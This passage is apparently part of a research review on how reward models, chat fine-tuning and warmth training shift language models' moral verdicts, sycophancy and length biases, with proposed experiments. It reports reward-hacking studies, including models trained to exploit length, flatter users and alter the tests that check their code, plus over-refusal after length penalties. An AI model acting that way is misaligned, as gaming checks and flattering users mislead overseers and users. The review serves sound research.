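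How closely a reward model matched people's opinions overall depended mostly on the model. But the models tended to match the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. They most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Prompting a reward model to answer as a member of a group rarely brought it closer to that group's opinions.

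The study has no information about the raters, so it can't show whether they held these opinions. The result seems to conflict with the secular lean in EVALUESTEER. However, the two studies used different models and questions, and Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so both findings could be correct.

Elle's method may also have influenced the ranking. If a reward model gives the possible answers similar scores, softmax spreads its percentages almost evenly, and an even spread is closest to groups whose members disagree most with one another. Elle found poor matches with people at the political extremes, which is consistent with this explanation. One test would be to check which groups an entirely even spread matches best.

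Ghate and colleagues connect the secular lean to earlier findings that language models' values resemble those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They mention pretraining text and raters as likely sources, but researchers can't separate the two from the lean alone. To find out what raters contribute, researchers would need to know the raters' opinions as well as their choices.

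### Biases that appear after chat fine-tuning

Developers turn a pretrained model into a chatbot by training it on example conversations and preference data, often with extra safety training. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found moral biases that seem to arise during this training. They gave moral dilemmas to people and to four chat models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1.

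The chat models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, including in everyday dilemmas adapted from r/AmITheAsshole. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, the models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

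Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no". Someone who would answer "yes" to "Was I wrong to do this?" should answer "no" to "Would I have been wrong not to?", but the models too often answered "no" to both. This bias ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 percentage points across the models, compared with 4.6 points in people.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes how researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the origin of the two biases. The chat version had both, while the pretrained version had neither. Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, also had neither, so not all fine-tuning causes them. Maier attributes the biases to training the model towards what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot.

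This is the best evidence here that post-training can introduce a moral lean, but it doesn't show that preference training or style was the cause, because the chat version also went through every other training stage that Meta added. Raters might have preferred cautious advice, or the example conversations might have contained a lot of it. Rewarding a careful tone could also have favoured inaction, since "it may be best to leave things as they are" sounds more careful than "you should intervene".

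The bias towards "no" may not be a moral position. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 dilemmas. Huang varied whether the question asked if the model approved or opposed, and which answer came first. In further tests, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

On a scale from −1 to 1, where negative values favour "no", Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of −0.91. Of this, −0.70 came from the word itself and −0.21 from the order of the options. With neutral labels, the model had no clear preference for the negative verdict. GPT-5.6-Luna without extended reasoning had almost no bias in the ordinary yes-or-no test. But with neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whether the question asked about approving or opposing, so it didn't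 show a consistent moral view either.

Huang found that free-text answers avoid much of this problem. When the models stated a decision in their own words and a separate model classified it, the results agreed well with ratings on a numerical scale (median correlation 0.87). Huang didn't retest the preference for inaction, which remains the stronger candidate for a moral leaning acquired in chat fine-tuning.

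Even a bias that first appears after fine-tuning may originate in pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases in two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. One was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems believable. On valid arguments, both pretrained models scored close to zero for this bias. After fine-tuning on different instruction datasets, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32.

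To test whether the datasets were responsible, Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each model on both datasets, with three random seeds for each combination. Across all the biases, models with the same pretraining were more alike than models with the same fine-tuning data. They conclude that pretraining can leave a latent tendency that fine-tuning brings out. Llama's preference for inaction could be such a tendency, but their experiment used example instructions and answers rather than preference data, and few of the biases were moral.

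### An experiment to separate the origins

The same exchange of models and data could show why a reward model favours a moral position. Researchers would write answers to questions like the one about the wedding, giving each verdict in both a warm and a cool style. They would then assemble three sets of comparisons: one in which the "not wrong" answers are warmer on average, one in which the two verdicts are equally warm, and one in which the "wrong" answers are warmer. They would train a reward model on each set and test it on new questions, using pairs of answers that differ in verdict but are equally warm.

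Let G be the average score of "not wrong" minus that of "wrong" in the test, and g the average difference in warmth between those verdicts in the training comparisons. If the influences simply add up, then

G = b + d + (1 − λ)g.

Here b is what remains of the starting model's lean, d is the effect of raters preferring the verdict itself, and (1 − λ)g is the bonus from proxy learning. As before, λ is closer to 1 when the reward model measures warmth more accurately.

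Suppose G is 0.5 when g is 0.4, 0.3 when g is zero, and 0.1 when g is −0.4. G changes by half as much as g, so λ is 0.5, and proxy learning contributes 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4) to G in the first set. The 0.3 that remains in the balanced set, where g is zero, must come from the starting model or the raters.

The researchers could separate the effect of the raters' preference for the verdict from that of the starting model by relabelling the balanced comparisons with a simulated rater that always chooses based on warmth, which makes d zero. If G then fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the raters' preference would account for 0.2 and the starting model for 0.1. Training from a different base model, or from the pretrained version instead of the chat version, would show where the remaining 0.1 came from.

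| Source of the preference | Change that should alter it |
|---|---|
| Proxy learning | Reversing which verdict is warmer in the training comparisons |
| Raters' preference for the verdict | Replacing the raters with one that chooses only on warmth |
| Pretraining | Using a different base model with the same comparisons |
| Chat fine-tuning | Starting from the pretrained version of the same model |

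Each combination would need several random seeds, because training runs can differ by chance. The sources may also interact, which the experiment could detect. For example, if one base model measures warmth better than another, G would change less with g for that model. Researchers would still have to ask raters for their own verdicts first, as described earlier, to tell agreement with "not wrong" apart from the warmth of being cleared.

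An easier test is already possible. Christian and colleagues have published copies of their reward models from every 1,000 steps of training, and anyone could use each copy to score the answers about values that Ghate and colleagues have published. If the secular lean is strongest in the earliest copies and then fades, it probably came from the starting models. If it grows in both the Llama and the Gemma versions, the preference data are the more likely source. The next step would then be to check whether the secular answers in those data were also the more formal ones.

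## Does training a model's style change its verdicts?

The Reddit length gap and the Arena votes for agreeable replies are correlations, so they can't show whether a model trained to sound warmer would also start excusing people. The training might change only its wording. To find out, researchers have to change a model's style and then check what else has changed. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) did this for warmth in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, but they tested factual questions, not moral ones.

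### Rewriting replies to sound warmer

The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) started with the 3,667 replies in 1,617 conversations that people had held with ChatGPT and shared online. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in the voice of the user's closest friend. Under the instructions included in the preprint, it was to keep every fact and add little length, while expressing empathy, offering reassurance, validating the user's feelings and using words such as "we". The researchers checked 50 of the rewritten replies by hand.

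They then trained five models to imitate the warm replies: two Llama models, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o. This is supervised fine-tuning, which uses no raters, comparisons or reward model, so it tests whether changing a model's style also changes other things about the model, but not whether rewarding a style has that effect.

If GPT-4o followed its instructions, the warm replies took the same positions as the originals. Any new tendency to agree with users would then have to come from an association the models already had. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest one: people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other. But an instruction to reassure and validate could also change what a reply says, especially in personal advice, and a check of 50 replies would miss uncommon changes.

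The models answered open-ended questions with known answers on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models', ranging from 4.9 points higher on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine. All of these averages are below the paper's headline range of 10 to 30 points. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap grew to 11.9 points.

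To measure sycophancy, the researchers added a wrong belief to the question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The gap was then 11 points, up from about 7 on plain questions. So only around 4 of the 11 points depend on the user stating an opinion, and the warm models would probably have made the other mistakes anyway. In one example, a warm Mistral-Small is asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. It apologises for an earlier mix-up and tells the user "You're absolutely right", although the printed question contains no opinion, and then names the wrong man.

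The warm models also wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters against 877. Longer answers were slightly more accurate, but adjusting for length only reduced the average gap from 7.4 points to 7.0. In the Reddit data, replies that endorsed the poster were also shorter. But if the shared ChatGPT replies were shorter than what these models usually write, that may explain the warm models' shorter answers.

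Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks on whether warmth was responsible. The warm models did about as well as the originals on multiple-choice knowledge questions and school mathematics, except that the smallest Llama scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge questions. They also refused harmful requests about as often. As a more direct control, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the warmth from the rewritten replies, then trained Qwen-32B, the larger Llama and GPT-4o itself on these cold versions. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

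### Was warmth the cause?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that a control was missing, namely a model trained on the same conversations with the replies left unchanged. Fine-tuning on long, chatty conversations can make a model worse at short factual questions whatever the tone, because the training data don't resemble the test. The control is needed to measure the effect of this mismatch, called distribution shift.

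The researchers rebuilt the dataset at about ten times its original size, with 15,870 conversations. They took three models of around 8 billion parameters and trained one version of each on the original replies and another on warm rewrites.

| Test (before training / original replies / warm replies) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions, correct | 74% / 65% / 65% | 82% / 73% / 76% | 73% / 70% / 71% |
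| General knowledge, correct | 66% / 64% / 60% | 54% / 49% / 45% | 49% / 35% / 44% |
| Picks the opinion the user stated | 96% / 96% / 96% | 94% / 96% / 96% | 96% / 98% / 97% |

On common misconceptions, training on the original replies lowered scores at least as much as training on the warm ones. On general knowledge, Llama and Qwen lost four more points with the warm replies than with the originals, but DeepSeek lost much less with the warm replies. A researcher who compared only the first and last figures in each cell for these models would have attributed losses to warmth that mostly had another cause.

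The bottom row comes closest to a test of stance. Shi and colleagues used 900 multiple-choice questions on philosophy, language research and American politics, each with a profile of a user who holds a particular view. Warm training did not consistently change how often a model chose the user's answer. But all three models already chose it at least 94% of the time, so the rate could barely rise. Warmth might still affect a model that disagrees with its users more often.

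Shi and colleagues' control also doesn't fully explain the earlier results. Ibrahim and colleagues trained warm and cold models on the same conversations in different styles, and the two groups then differed in how often they corrected a mistaken user. Distribution shift should have hurt both groups, though the cold style, which is direct and focused on information, could have made up for the loss. Without a neutral version of those larger models, we can't say how much of the gap comes from warmth doing harm and how much from coldness helping. Ibrahim and colleagues also acknowledge that the cold replies may have differed from the warm ones in other ways.

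The earlier study made cold versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, a 70-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o, while Shi and colleagues' neutral versions were all of much smaller models. Shi and colleagues also tested misconceptions and medicine with multiple-choice questions, whereas the earlier study's warm models did worse in open answers but held up on multiple-choice knowledge tests. A warm model may be able to pick the right answer from a list but fail to give it in conversation.

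Experiments that change only a model's instructions involve no training, so they avoid the problem of distribution shift. When Ibrahim and colleagues told Qwen-32B and the larger Llama to behave like a caring friend, the models made more errors when the user stated a wrong belief. The increase was up to 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama, though it was less consistent than after fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues gave a similar instruction to GPT-4o-mini, and its general-knowledge score fell from 73% to 62%. Their scoring required an exact match, so it may have marked some correct answers wrong because of their friendlier wording. The same instruction raised the small Llama's score in school mathematics from 39% to 65%, perhaps because any detailed instruction helped it to reason.

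Another experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that training for warmth can affect what a model will say. They had GPT-4o answer 4,803 prompts that resembled the tests, each once in a warm tone and once in a tone suited to the subject, such as direct for mathematics and firm where a user might be seeking agreement. They then trained models on these answers and tested them on MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure still states what it believes. The always-warm versions scored 27%, 22% and 55%, and the versions with varied tone scored 42%, 51% and 62%. With 125 questions, the smallest of these gaps could be chance, but the other two are less likely to be.

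But GPT-4o wrote both sets of answers from scratch, so the firm ones may have corrected users where the warm ones deferred to them. If so, asking for a different tone also changed the substance of the answers, and the models learned that difference. And in the experiment with the shared ChatGPT conversations, where the warm replies were rewrites, the warm models scored higher on MASK than the neutral ones.

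The two teams also got different results for emotional users. Shi and colleagues put questions inside sad, angry, happy or desperate messages, and found that models became slightly less likely to adopt the user's opinion and more honest on MASK. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the harm from warmth was greater when users were sad. Someone asking about a missed wedding is often upset, so it matters which result would apply to personal advice.

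Together, these studies give moderate evidence that training for warmth can make larger models less likely to correct a user's factual mistake. They don't support a general rule that warmth makes models inaccurate.

Only Shi and colleagues rewarded warmth directly, in a preliminary test. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the reward was mostly an empathy score, plus terms for length and quality. The model became more empathetic, but it did worse on factual recall and on the MASK honesty benchmark, and it disagreed with users slightly less often. This was a single run on one model, so it justifies a more thorough experiment but doesn't establish much by itself.

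### Does exploiting length also teach agreement?

Style and agreement might also be linked inside the reward model. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama-2-7B to find answers that a reward model scored highly for bad reasons. One version learned to exploit a preference for long answers, another learned to exploit a preference for agreement, and a third learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by altering the tests that checked its code.

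The overlap between sycophancy and padding mentioned earlier comes from a plot of the reward model's internal activations, in which the programming cheats formed a separate cluster nearby. The plot used t-SNE, a method that reduces thousands of dimensions to two and can distort distances. A second result makes the overlap more convincing. The researchers trained a small classifier to recognise sycophancy from the activations, and it scored 0.82 on new sycophantic answers, 0.77 on padded ones and only 0.58 on programming cheats (guessing would score 0.5).

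They then checked whether a model trained on one exploit had also picked up the others.

| Trained to exploit | Sycophancy | Length exploitation | Programming cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.2% | 8.1% | 4.2% |
| Sycophancy | 72.4% | 35.2% | 28.3% |
| Length | 41.8% | 52.3% | 22.6% |
| Programming | 58.7% | 31.4% | 61.3% |

Learning to exploit length raised sycophancy by 5.6 points, though with three seeds per experiment, chance may explain part of such a small increase. Learning to cheat at programming raised it by 22.5 points, even though the reward model's activations for those cheats were less similar to its activations for sycophancy. If exploits transferred because their activations were similar, length should have had the larger effect. The models may instead have learned a general habit of looking for whatever earns a high score.

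The reverse effect was much stronger, with training on sycophancy raising length exploitation by 27 points. But a style preference can change a position only if style influences agreement, and the evidence for that is weak. Lamparth and colleagues also found no significant change in sycophancy when they penalised length. Beigi and colleagues, meanwhile, counted agreement as giving up a correct factual answer after the user objected. A model that learned to do this might also drop a moral judgment, but they didn't test that.

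### Can a preference pass through unrelated text?

In the experiments so far, the training data resembled the conversations in which researchers tested the model. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, removed almost all of that resemblance. They had a small model write lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was a second copy of the model that had been told it loved a particular animal, such as elephants, or had been fine-tuned to prefer it. The judge scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text, and the researchers used GRPO to train the first model to write lists that scored well. The lists could not contain the animal's name.

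Kim and Choi paired each run with another that had the same starting point but a judge with a different favourite animal. After 80 updates, they compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two animals' names as answers to questions about its preferences. They tested 46 settings, using various animals and two models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. In 17 settings, the models had moved towards their own judge's favourite by more than chance would explain.

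The effects were tiny. A typical effect changed the relative probability of the two names by about 7% between the twin runs, and the animal a model named when answering freely hardly ever changed.

Selection among answers can't explain this, because no list is about elephants. The explanation lies in the parameters that the model uses for every task. Let B be the model's preference for one animal over the other, measured as a difference in log-probability. A single update changes it by approximately

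change in B ≈ η × Σ A(c) × k(c),

where the sum runs over the lists c that the model wrote, η is the learning rate and A(c) is how far the judge scored a list above the others in its group. The last factor, k(c), is how much more probable the list becomes when the model's parameters move towards preferring the first animal. In the table of probabilities that Soubki and colleagues simulated, k would be zero for every list, since changing one entry leaves the answers to other prompts alone. In a neural network it usually isn't zero.

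To test whether the judge's preference was the cause, Kim and Choi had both judges score every list. They split each score into the part the judges shared (the average of their scores) and the part on which they differed. When they trained on the shared part alone, the models changed as much overall as before but no longer acquired the judge's preference. The removed part made up only a few per cent of the variation in the reward. They ran this test in two settings, with eight pairs of runs in each.

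The researchers also tried judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and measured how the trained models described their own manner. By the end of training, the models' self-descriptions had moved towards the judge's preference in four of 12 settings and away from it in two. The models answered no moral questions, and the choices implied by their answers moved by at most about one percentage point.

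The same formula could apply to moral verdicts. Let B be the log odds of "not wrong" over "wrong" on the wedding question, and let c be a warm answer about how to cook rice. If moving the model towards "not wrong" also makes its warm cooking answers more probable, rewarding warmth in cooking answers would push the model towards excusing the guest. A researcher could estimate k for such answers before training. The estimate might predict the change poorly, since similar measurements in Kim and Choi's experiment correlated only moderately with the final change (about 0.5), and the alignment sometimes reversed during training.

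A judge could also pass on its own moral leaning, such as the secular one that Ghate and colleagues found, while scoring text on another subject. For now there is little reason to expect a large effect, because Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family or was a larger model from the same family.

### An experiment on moral verdicts

None of these studies changed only a model's style and then asked it who was in the wrong.

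Shi and colleagues' data and code are public, so an easy first experiment could train one copy of a model on the original replies and another on the warm rewrites, then give both the Reddit posts from the earlier sections. This would test whether learning to imitate a warm style changes a model's verdicts. To test the effect of a reward, researchers would need to train several copies of one chat model by reinforcement learning, with a different reward for each.

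The main copy would be rewarded for warmth on questions about personal conflicts. For a second copy, the reward would be each answer's warmth minus the average warmth of the sampled answers that gave the same verdict on the same question. A "you were wrong" would then get the same reward as a "not wrong" if both exceeded the average warmth for their verdict by the same amount. Verdict and reward would be uncorrelated, so the covariance formula given earlier predicts no first-order change in verdicts. A third copy would be rewarded for warmth only on questions without moral content, such as recipes and travel plans. A fourth and fifth copy would be controls, one rewarded for coldness and the other given scores unrelated to style. Training should continue until all five copies have moved about equally far from the reference policy.

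The table shows how the verdicts should change under each of three explanations, assuming the model's warm answers are already more lenient than its others.

| Reward | Selection among its answers | A general habit of siding with the user | Only the wording changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, personal conflicts | More lenient | More lenient | None |
| Warmth relative to answers with the same verdict | Little or none | More lenient, probably by less | None |
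| Warmth, no moral content | None | More lenient | None |
| Coldness, personal conflicts | Harsher | Harsher | None |
| Unrelated to style | None | None | None |

A model that becomes "more lenient" could be siding more with the user or judging the guest less harshly whoever asks, and testing only the guest's version of the question wouldn't show which. Let g be the share of answers that say the guest wasn't wrong when the guest asks, and f the share when the friend asks. The average, (g + f)/2, measures the model's view of the case, and the difference, g − f, measures its tendency to side with the user. Suppose g is 0.5 and f is 0.3 before training. If they become 0.6 and 0.2, the average is still 0.4 but the difference has doubled from 0.2 to 0.4, so the model has become more sycophantic without changing its view of missed weddings. If they become 0.6 and 0.4, the average has risen to 0.5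 and the difference is still 0.2, so the model has become more lenient towards the guest whoever is asking.

Policy questions also need users from both sides of each issue. Shi and colleagues used 141 conservative and 159 liberal profiles for their political questions. If a model's own politics had moved left, it would have agreed more with the liberals and less with the conservatives, so its overall agreement rate would have barely changed.

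The researchers should record the model's one-word verdict, its decision in its own words and whether its open-ended advice endorses the user, since these can change independently. They should also include posts where readers cleared the poster, to help distinguish leniency from random error. If training merely damaged the model, its verdicts might become more random, clearing more of the posters whom readers blamed and blaming more of those whom readers cleared. A more lenient model would clear more posters in both groups.

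The hardest part may be scoring warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues used human ratings along with an automatic measure that compares how likely a text is to follow "My friend said" and "The stranger said". When Shi and colleagues tested this measure on pairs of answers, it matched people's choice of the more empathetic one only 31% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o as a judge. Empathy and friendliness aren't quite the same, so rewarding one could produce a different model from rewarding the other. The scorer must also give equal marks to equally warm answers with opposite verdicts, or the experiment would reward the verdict directly. The researchers could check this with answers like the four in the wedding grid.

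The experiment would also have to be fairly large. In the earlier worked example, a style preference about as strong as the one for length on Chatbot Arena would raise the share of "not wrong" answers from 50% to 57%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change that large, researchers would need about 800 dilemmas, each answered once by the model before training and once after. They would also need several training runs per reward.

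## Does correcting for style remove the effect on positions?

A style-controlled score on Chatbot Arena estimates how well a model would do if every model wrote in the same style, but it doesn't measure which positions the winning answers took. Suppose two chatbots write in the same style, but one tells 80% of people like the wedding guest that they weren't wrong, and the other tells 40%. If voters like hearing that, the lenient chatbot will win more often. The style terms can't explain those wins, so the regression counts them toward the chatbot's strength, just as it counts wins for being better informed.

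If lenient answers are also shorter, the regression will attribute some of the voters' preference for leniency to a dislike of length. The error equals the preference for leniency times the covariance of leniency and length, divided by the variance of length. With the length gap in the Reddit data (about 0.28 standard deviations) and half of the answers lenient, the length coefficient would be too low by about 7% of the preference for leniency. A fairly strong preference of 0.5 in log odds would lower Arena's length coefficient of roughly 0.25 by only 0.035, so most of the effect would remain in the models' estimated strengths.

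### How controlling for length can mislead

Even a researcher who records stance has to decide whether to control for length, and the right decision depends on why length is correlated with voters' choices. The wedding question could produce at least three patterns.

Voters might prefer answers with the verdict "not wrong" by 0.2 in log odds and also prefer longer answers. If answers with either verdict are equally long on average, controlling for length leaves the estimated preference for "not wrong" at about 0.2.

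Or voters might not care about the verdict but prefer longer answers, by 0.5 for each standard deviation of length. If "wrong" answers are 0.4 standard deviations longer, because they have to explain the friend's side, they will have an advantage of 0.2. Controlling for length removes this advantage and correctly shows that voters have no preference between the verdicts when answers are equally long. But training on these votes would still push the model towards "wrong", and the controlled estimate leaves out that effect.

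Voters might also choose only by how carefully an answer considers the case, ignoring its verdict and length. Suppose careful answers tend to be longer, so that an answer's length is the sum of its care, unrelated noise with the same variance, and an extra 0.4 if the verdict is "wrong". Both verdicts win equally often. Among answers of equal length, though, the "not wrong" ones are more careful on average, because none of their length came from the verdict. The best estimate of an answer's care is half its length after subtracting any extra 0.4, so the regression estimates a preference of 0.2 for "not wrong" that no voter has. The arithmetic is the same as in proxy learning, with the researcher's regression in place of the reward model.

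| Why length goes with the choice | Lean without length control | Lean with length control |
|---|---|---|
| Voters like length, and both verdicts are equally long | 0.2 towards "not wrong" | 0.2 towards "not wrong" |
| Voters like length, and "wrong" answers are longer | 0.2 towards "wrong" | None |
| Voters like care, which also makes answers longer | None | 0.2 towards "not wrong" |

A researcher can't determine from the regression which row applies. An experiment could help. The researcher would lengthen some answers without changing their verdicts or how careful they are, then check whether voters choose differently.

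*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) uses two terms from causal inference to describe the effect of replacing one answer with another. The total effect includes everything that changes along with the answer, such as length. The controlled direct effect is what remains when length is held fixed. Style-controlled evaluation tries to estimate the direct effect, but training on the original votes responds to the total effect. Lamparth and colleagues add that most corrections for style remove only a statistical association. Estimating a direct effect requires an experiment or strong assumptions that preference data alone can't justify.

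### A regression with both stance and style

To find out which stance wins and how much style contributes, a researcher could fit this model to votes on moral questions:

log odds that a voter picks answer 1 over answer 2 = β₁ − β₂ + δ(a₁ − a₂) + γ(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) + κ(a₁ℓ₁ − a₂ℓ₂).

Here β₁ and β₂ are the strengths of the models that wrote the answers. The stance a is 1 for "not wrong" and 0 for "wrong", and ℓ is an answer's length in standard deviations above or below the average. The coefficient δ is the voters' preference for "not wrong" when both answers are of average length. The coefficient γ is how much voters like extra length in a "wrong" answer, and γ + κ is how much they like it in a "not wrong" answer.

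The interaction κ matters because voters might accept a short answer of "not wrong" but expect a long justification for "wrong", or the reverse. Suppose δ = 0.10 and κ = 0.20. Voters then prefer "not wrong" by 0.10 when both answers have average length and by 0.30 when both are one standard deviation longer. When both are one standard deviation shorter, voters prefer "wrong" by 0.10, a reversal that a single figure for "equal style" would hide.

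The researcher should also report the lean at the lengths the answers really have. If "not wrong" answers are 0.2 below the average length and "wrong" answers 0.2 above it, the difference in their average scores is

0.10 + 0.25 × (−0.4) + 0.20 × (−0.2) = −0.04.

The votes as a whole slightly favor "wrong", although voters prefer "not wrong" when both answers are of average length. Training with a reward model that learned these scores exactly would select for "wrong", because selection depends on the covariance of stance and reward across the answers the policy writes.

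Ideally, both answers in each pair would come from the same model, so that the strengths cancel. If they come from different models and one chatbot is lenient on every question, the analysis will count much of its leniency as strength. Other styles need their own terms, and the earlier caution about noisy measures of warmth applies to them too.

### Taking a style out of the reward

Developers can also correct the reward itself. In the earlier worked example, raters choose only on warmth and "not wrong" answers are 0.4 units warmer. Suppose a developer estimates how much weight the reward model gives to warmth among answers with the same stance, then subtracts exactly that much from every score. With β = 0.25 and half of the answers starting as "not wrong", the results would be:

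| How the reward model measures warmth | Share of "not wrong", original reward | Share of "not wrong", corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| With noise | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Not at all | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Correcting for style, like using a balanced reference policy, keeps a position from gaining because it is expressed warmly, but leaves in place any reward for the position itself. The correction should work best for features of style that reward models can measure easily, such as length.

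Real rewards depend on many features at once, so removing one can change how training affects the others. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. One possible cause is that GRPO usually rescales the scores. If length accounts for half of their variance, removing it makes every other feature count about 40% more.

Correlation is another. In Lamparth and colleagues' main example, an answer's features are normally distributed under the reference policy, each with a variance of 1, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The optimal policy's average for feature j is then

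Σ ρ(j, k) × c(k) / β,

where the sum runs over the features k, c(k) is the reward's weight on feature k, and ρ(j, k) is the correlation between j and k in the reference policy's answers. Removing length from the reward therefore changes the average of feature j by −ρ(j, length) × c(length)/β.

The sign of the correlation determines which way the other feature moves. Removing a reward for length makes a policy more confident if its confident answers tend to be shorter, and less confident if they tend to be longer. The definition of "substitution" covers both changes, provided that the answers don't also get better, although the word suggests only an increase.

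### Why a fixed set of answers isn't enough

Benchmarks for reward models mostly use answers collected in advance. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell a real fix from a shifted bias. Their proof uses the normal-distribution example. The reward is the sum of three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. Only quality truly matters, and the correction removes length. The reward model, the correction and the test answers stay the same throughout, and only the reference policy changes. At β = 1, four reference policies give four outcomes:

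| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Real fix |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but confidence shifts too |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Shifted bias |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Any test on the fixed answers gives the same result in all four rows, even if the testers know each answer's true quality. This is because the correlations that decide the outcome are in the policy, which the test doesn't measure. A bigger benchmark covering more biases therefore can't solve the problem by itself.

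The result depends on the test answers coming from a source other than the reference policy. If they come from that policy and β is known, a researcher can weight each answer by exp(reward/β) to estimate the outcome of training without running it. Lamparth and colleagues warn that this estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy often produces answers that the reference policy rarely produces.

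According to a companion theorem, a sufficient test is to train one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then compare the two policies' own answers for quality and for every other feature that might have shifted. The theorem follows almost directly from how the paper defines the outcomes. The test covers only changes in the averages of the features that researchers measure.

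This scheme is hard to apply to moral stance. A shift counts as substitution only if the feature is spurious, meaning that an answer's true quality doesn't depend on it once the other features are fixed. Most people would say the quality of an answer about the wedding depends on its verdict. A change in verdicts would then count as a change in quality, and measuring that change would require agreement on whether the guest was wrong. Developers can avoid this by reporting how often each policy gives each verdict, without deciding which policy is right.

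### What happened when researchers penalised length

Lamparth and colleagues tested their argument by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on general prompts. A Skywork reward model scored the answers, and the researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They trained four copies at each setting, then tested them on trivia questions, multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and a task in which the user disputes the model's answer.

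| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Abandons a correct answer after pushback | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. At the highest setting, it also made the model much worse at trivia and slightly more confident, and the model's confidence became a worse predictor of whether its answers were right. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them.

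The evidence that pressure moved from length to confidence is weaker. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, but only four of those points came from higher confidence and 15 from lower accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty removed hedging, which reward models already score lower, but they didn't test whether the reward model gave confident answers higher scores during these runs. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at the highest penalty is also wide, from 0.29 to 0.52.

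A length penalty may have other side effects with other models. Lamparth and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by a different group in which models trained with the same kind of penalty became too ready to refuse requests. A similar shift could make a model decline to give any verdict on a moral question.

Sycophancy did not change significantly at either penalty. The test measured whether the model gave up a correct fact when the user questioned it, which the untrained model already did 65% of the time. It didn't measure whether the model took the user's side in a quarrel. The researchers didn't track moral positions either, so the experiment shows that correcting for length can change other things about a model, but not whether it can change those positions.

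### A correction that worked only on average

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections on five reward models. One, post-hoc reward calibration, fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the scores. On a set of general prompts, this reduced the size of the correlation between reward and length across all answers from 0.316 to 0.037, averaged over the five models. But among answers to the same prompt, the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

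Correcting for length can create a bias towards shorter answers. Suppose hard questions get long answers with high scores, and easy questions get short answers with low scores. Across all questions, scores rise by 1 point per 100 words, but among answers to any one question they rise by only 0.2. Subtracting 1 point per 100 words removes the overall trend but makes scores fall by 0.8 points per 100 words within each question. Training and selection compare answers to the same question, so the corrected reward favours the shorter ones.

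On the general prompts, three of the four recent reward models favoured longer answers to the same prompt before calibration and shorter ones after it. The fourth already favoured shorter answers and did so more strongly after calibration. On school mathematics questions, all five models favoured longer answers after calibration. The same correction could therefore make a policy's answers shorter on some kinds of question and longer on others.

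Calibration had mostly small effects on quality. The original and calibrated versions of each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to a prompt, and a judge compared the two picks. After an adjustment for length, the calibrated version's pick won between 48.2% and 51.2% of the time. On mathematics, the largest change was a drop in one model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

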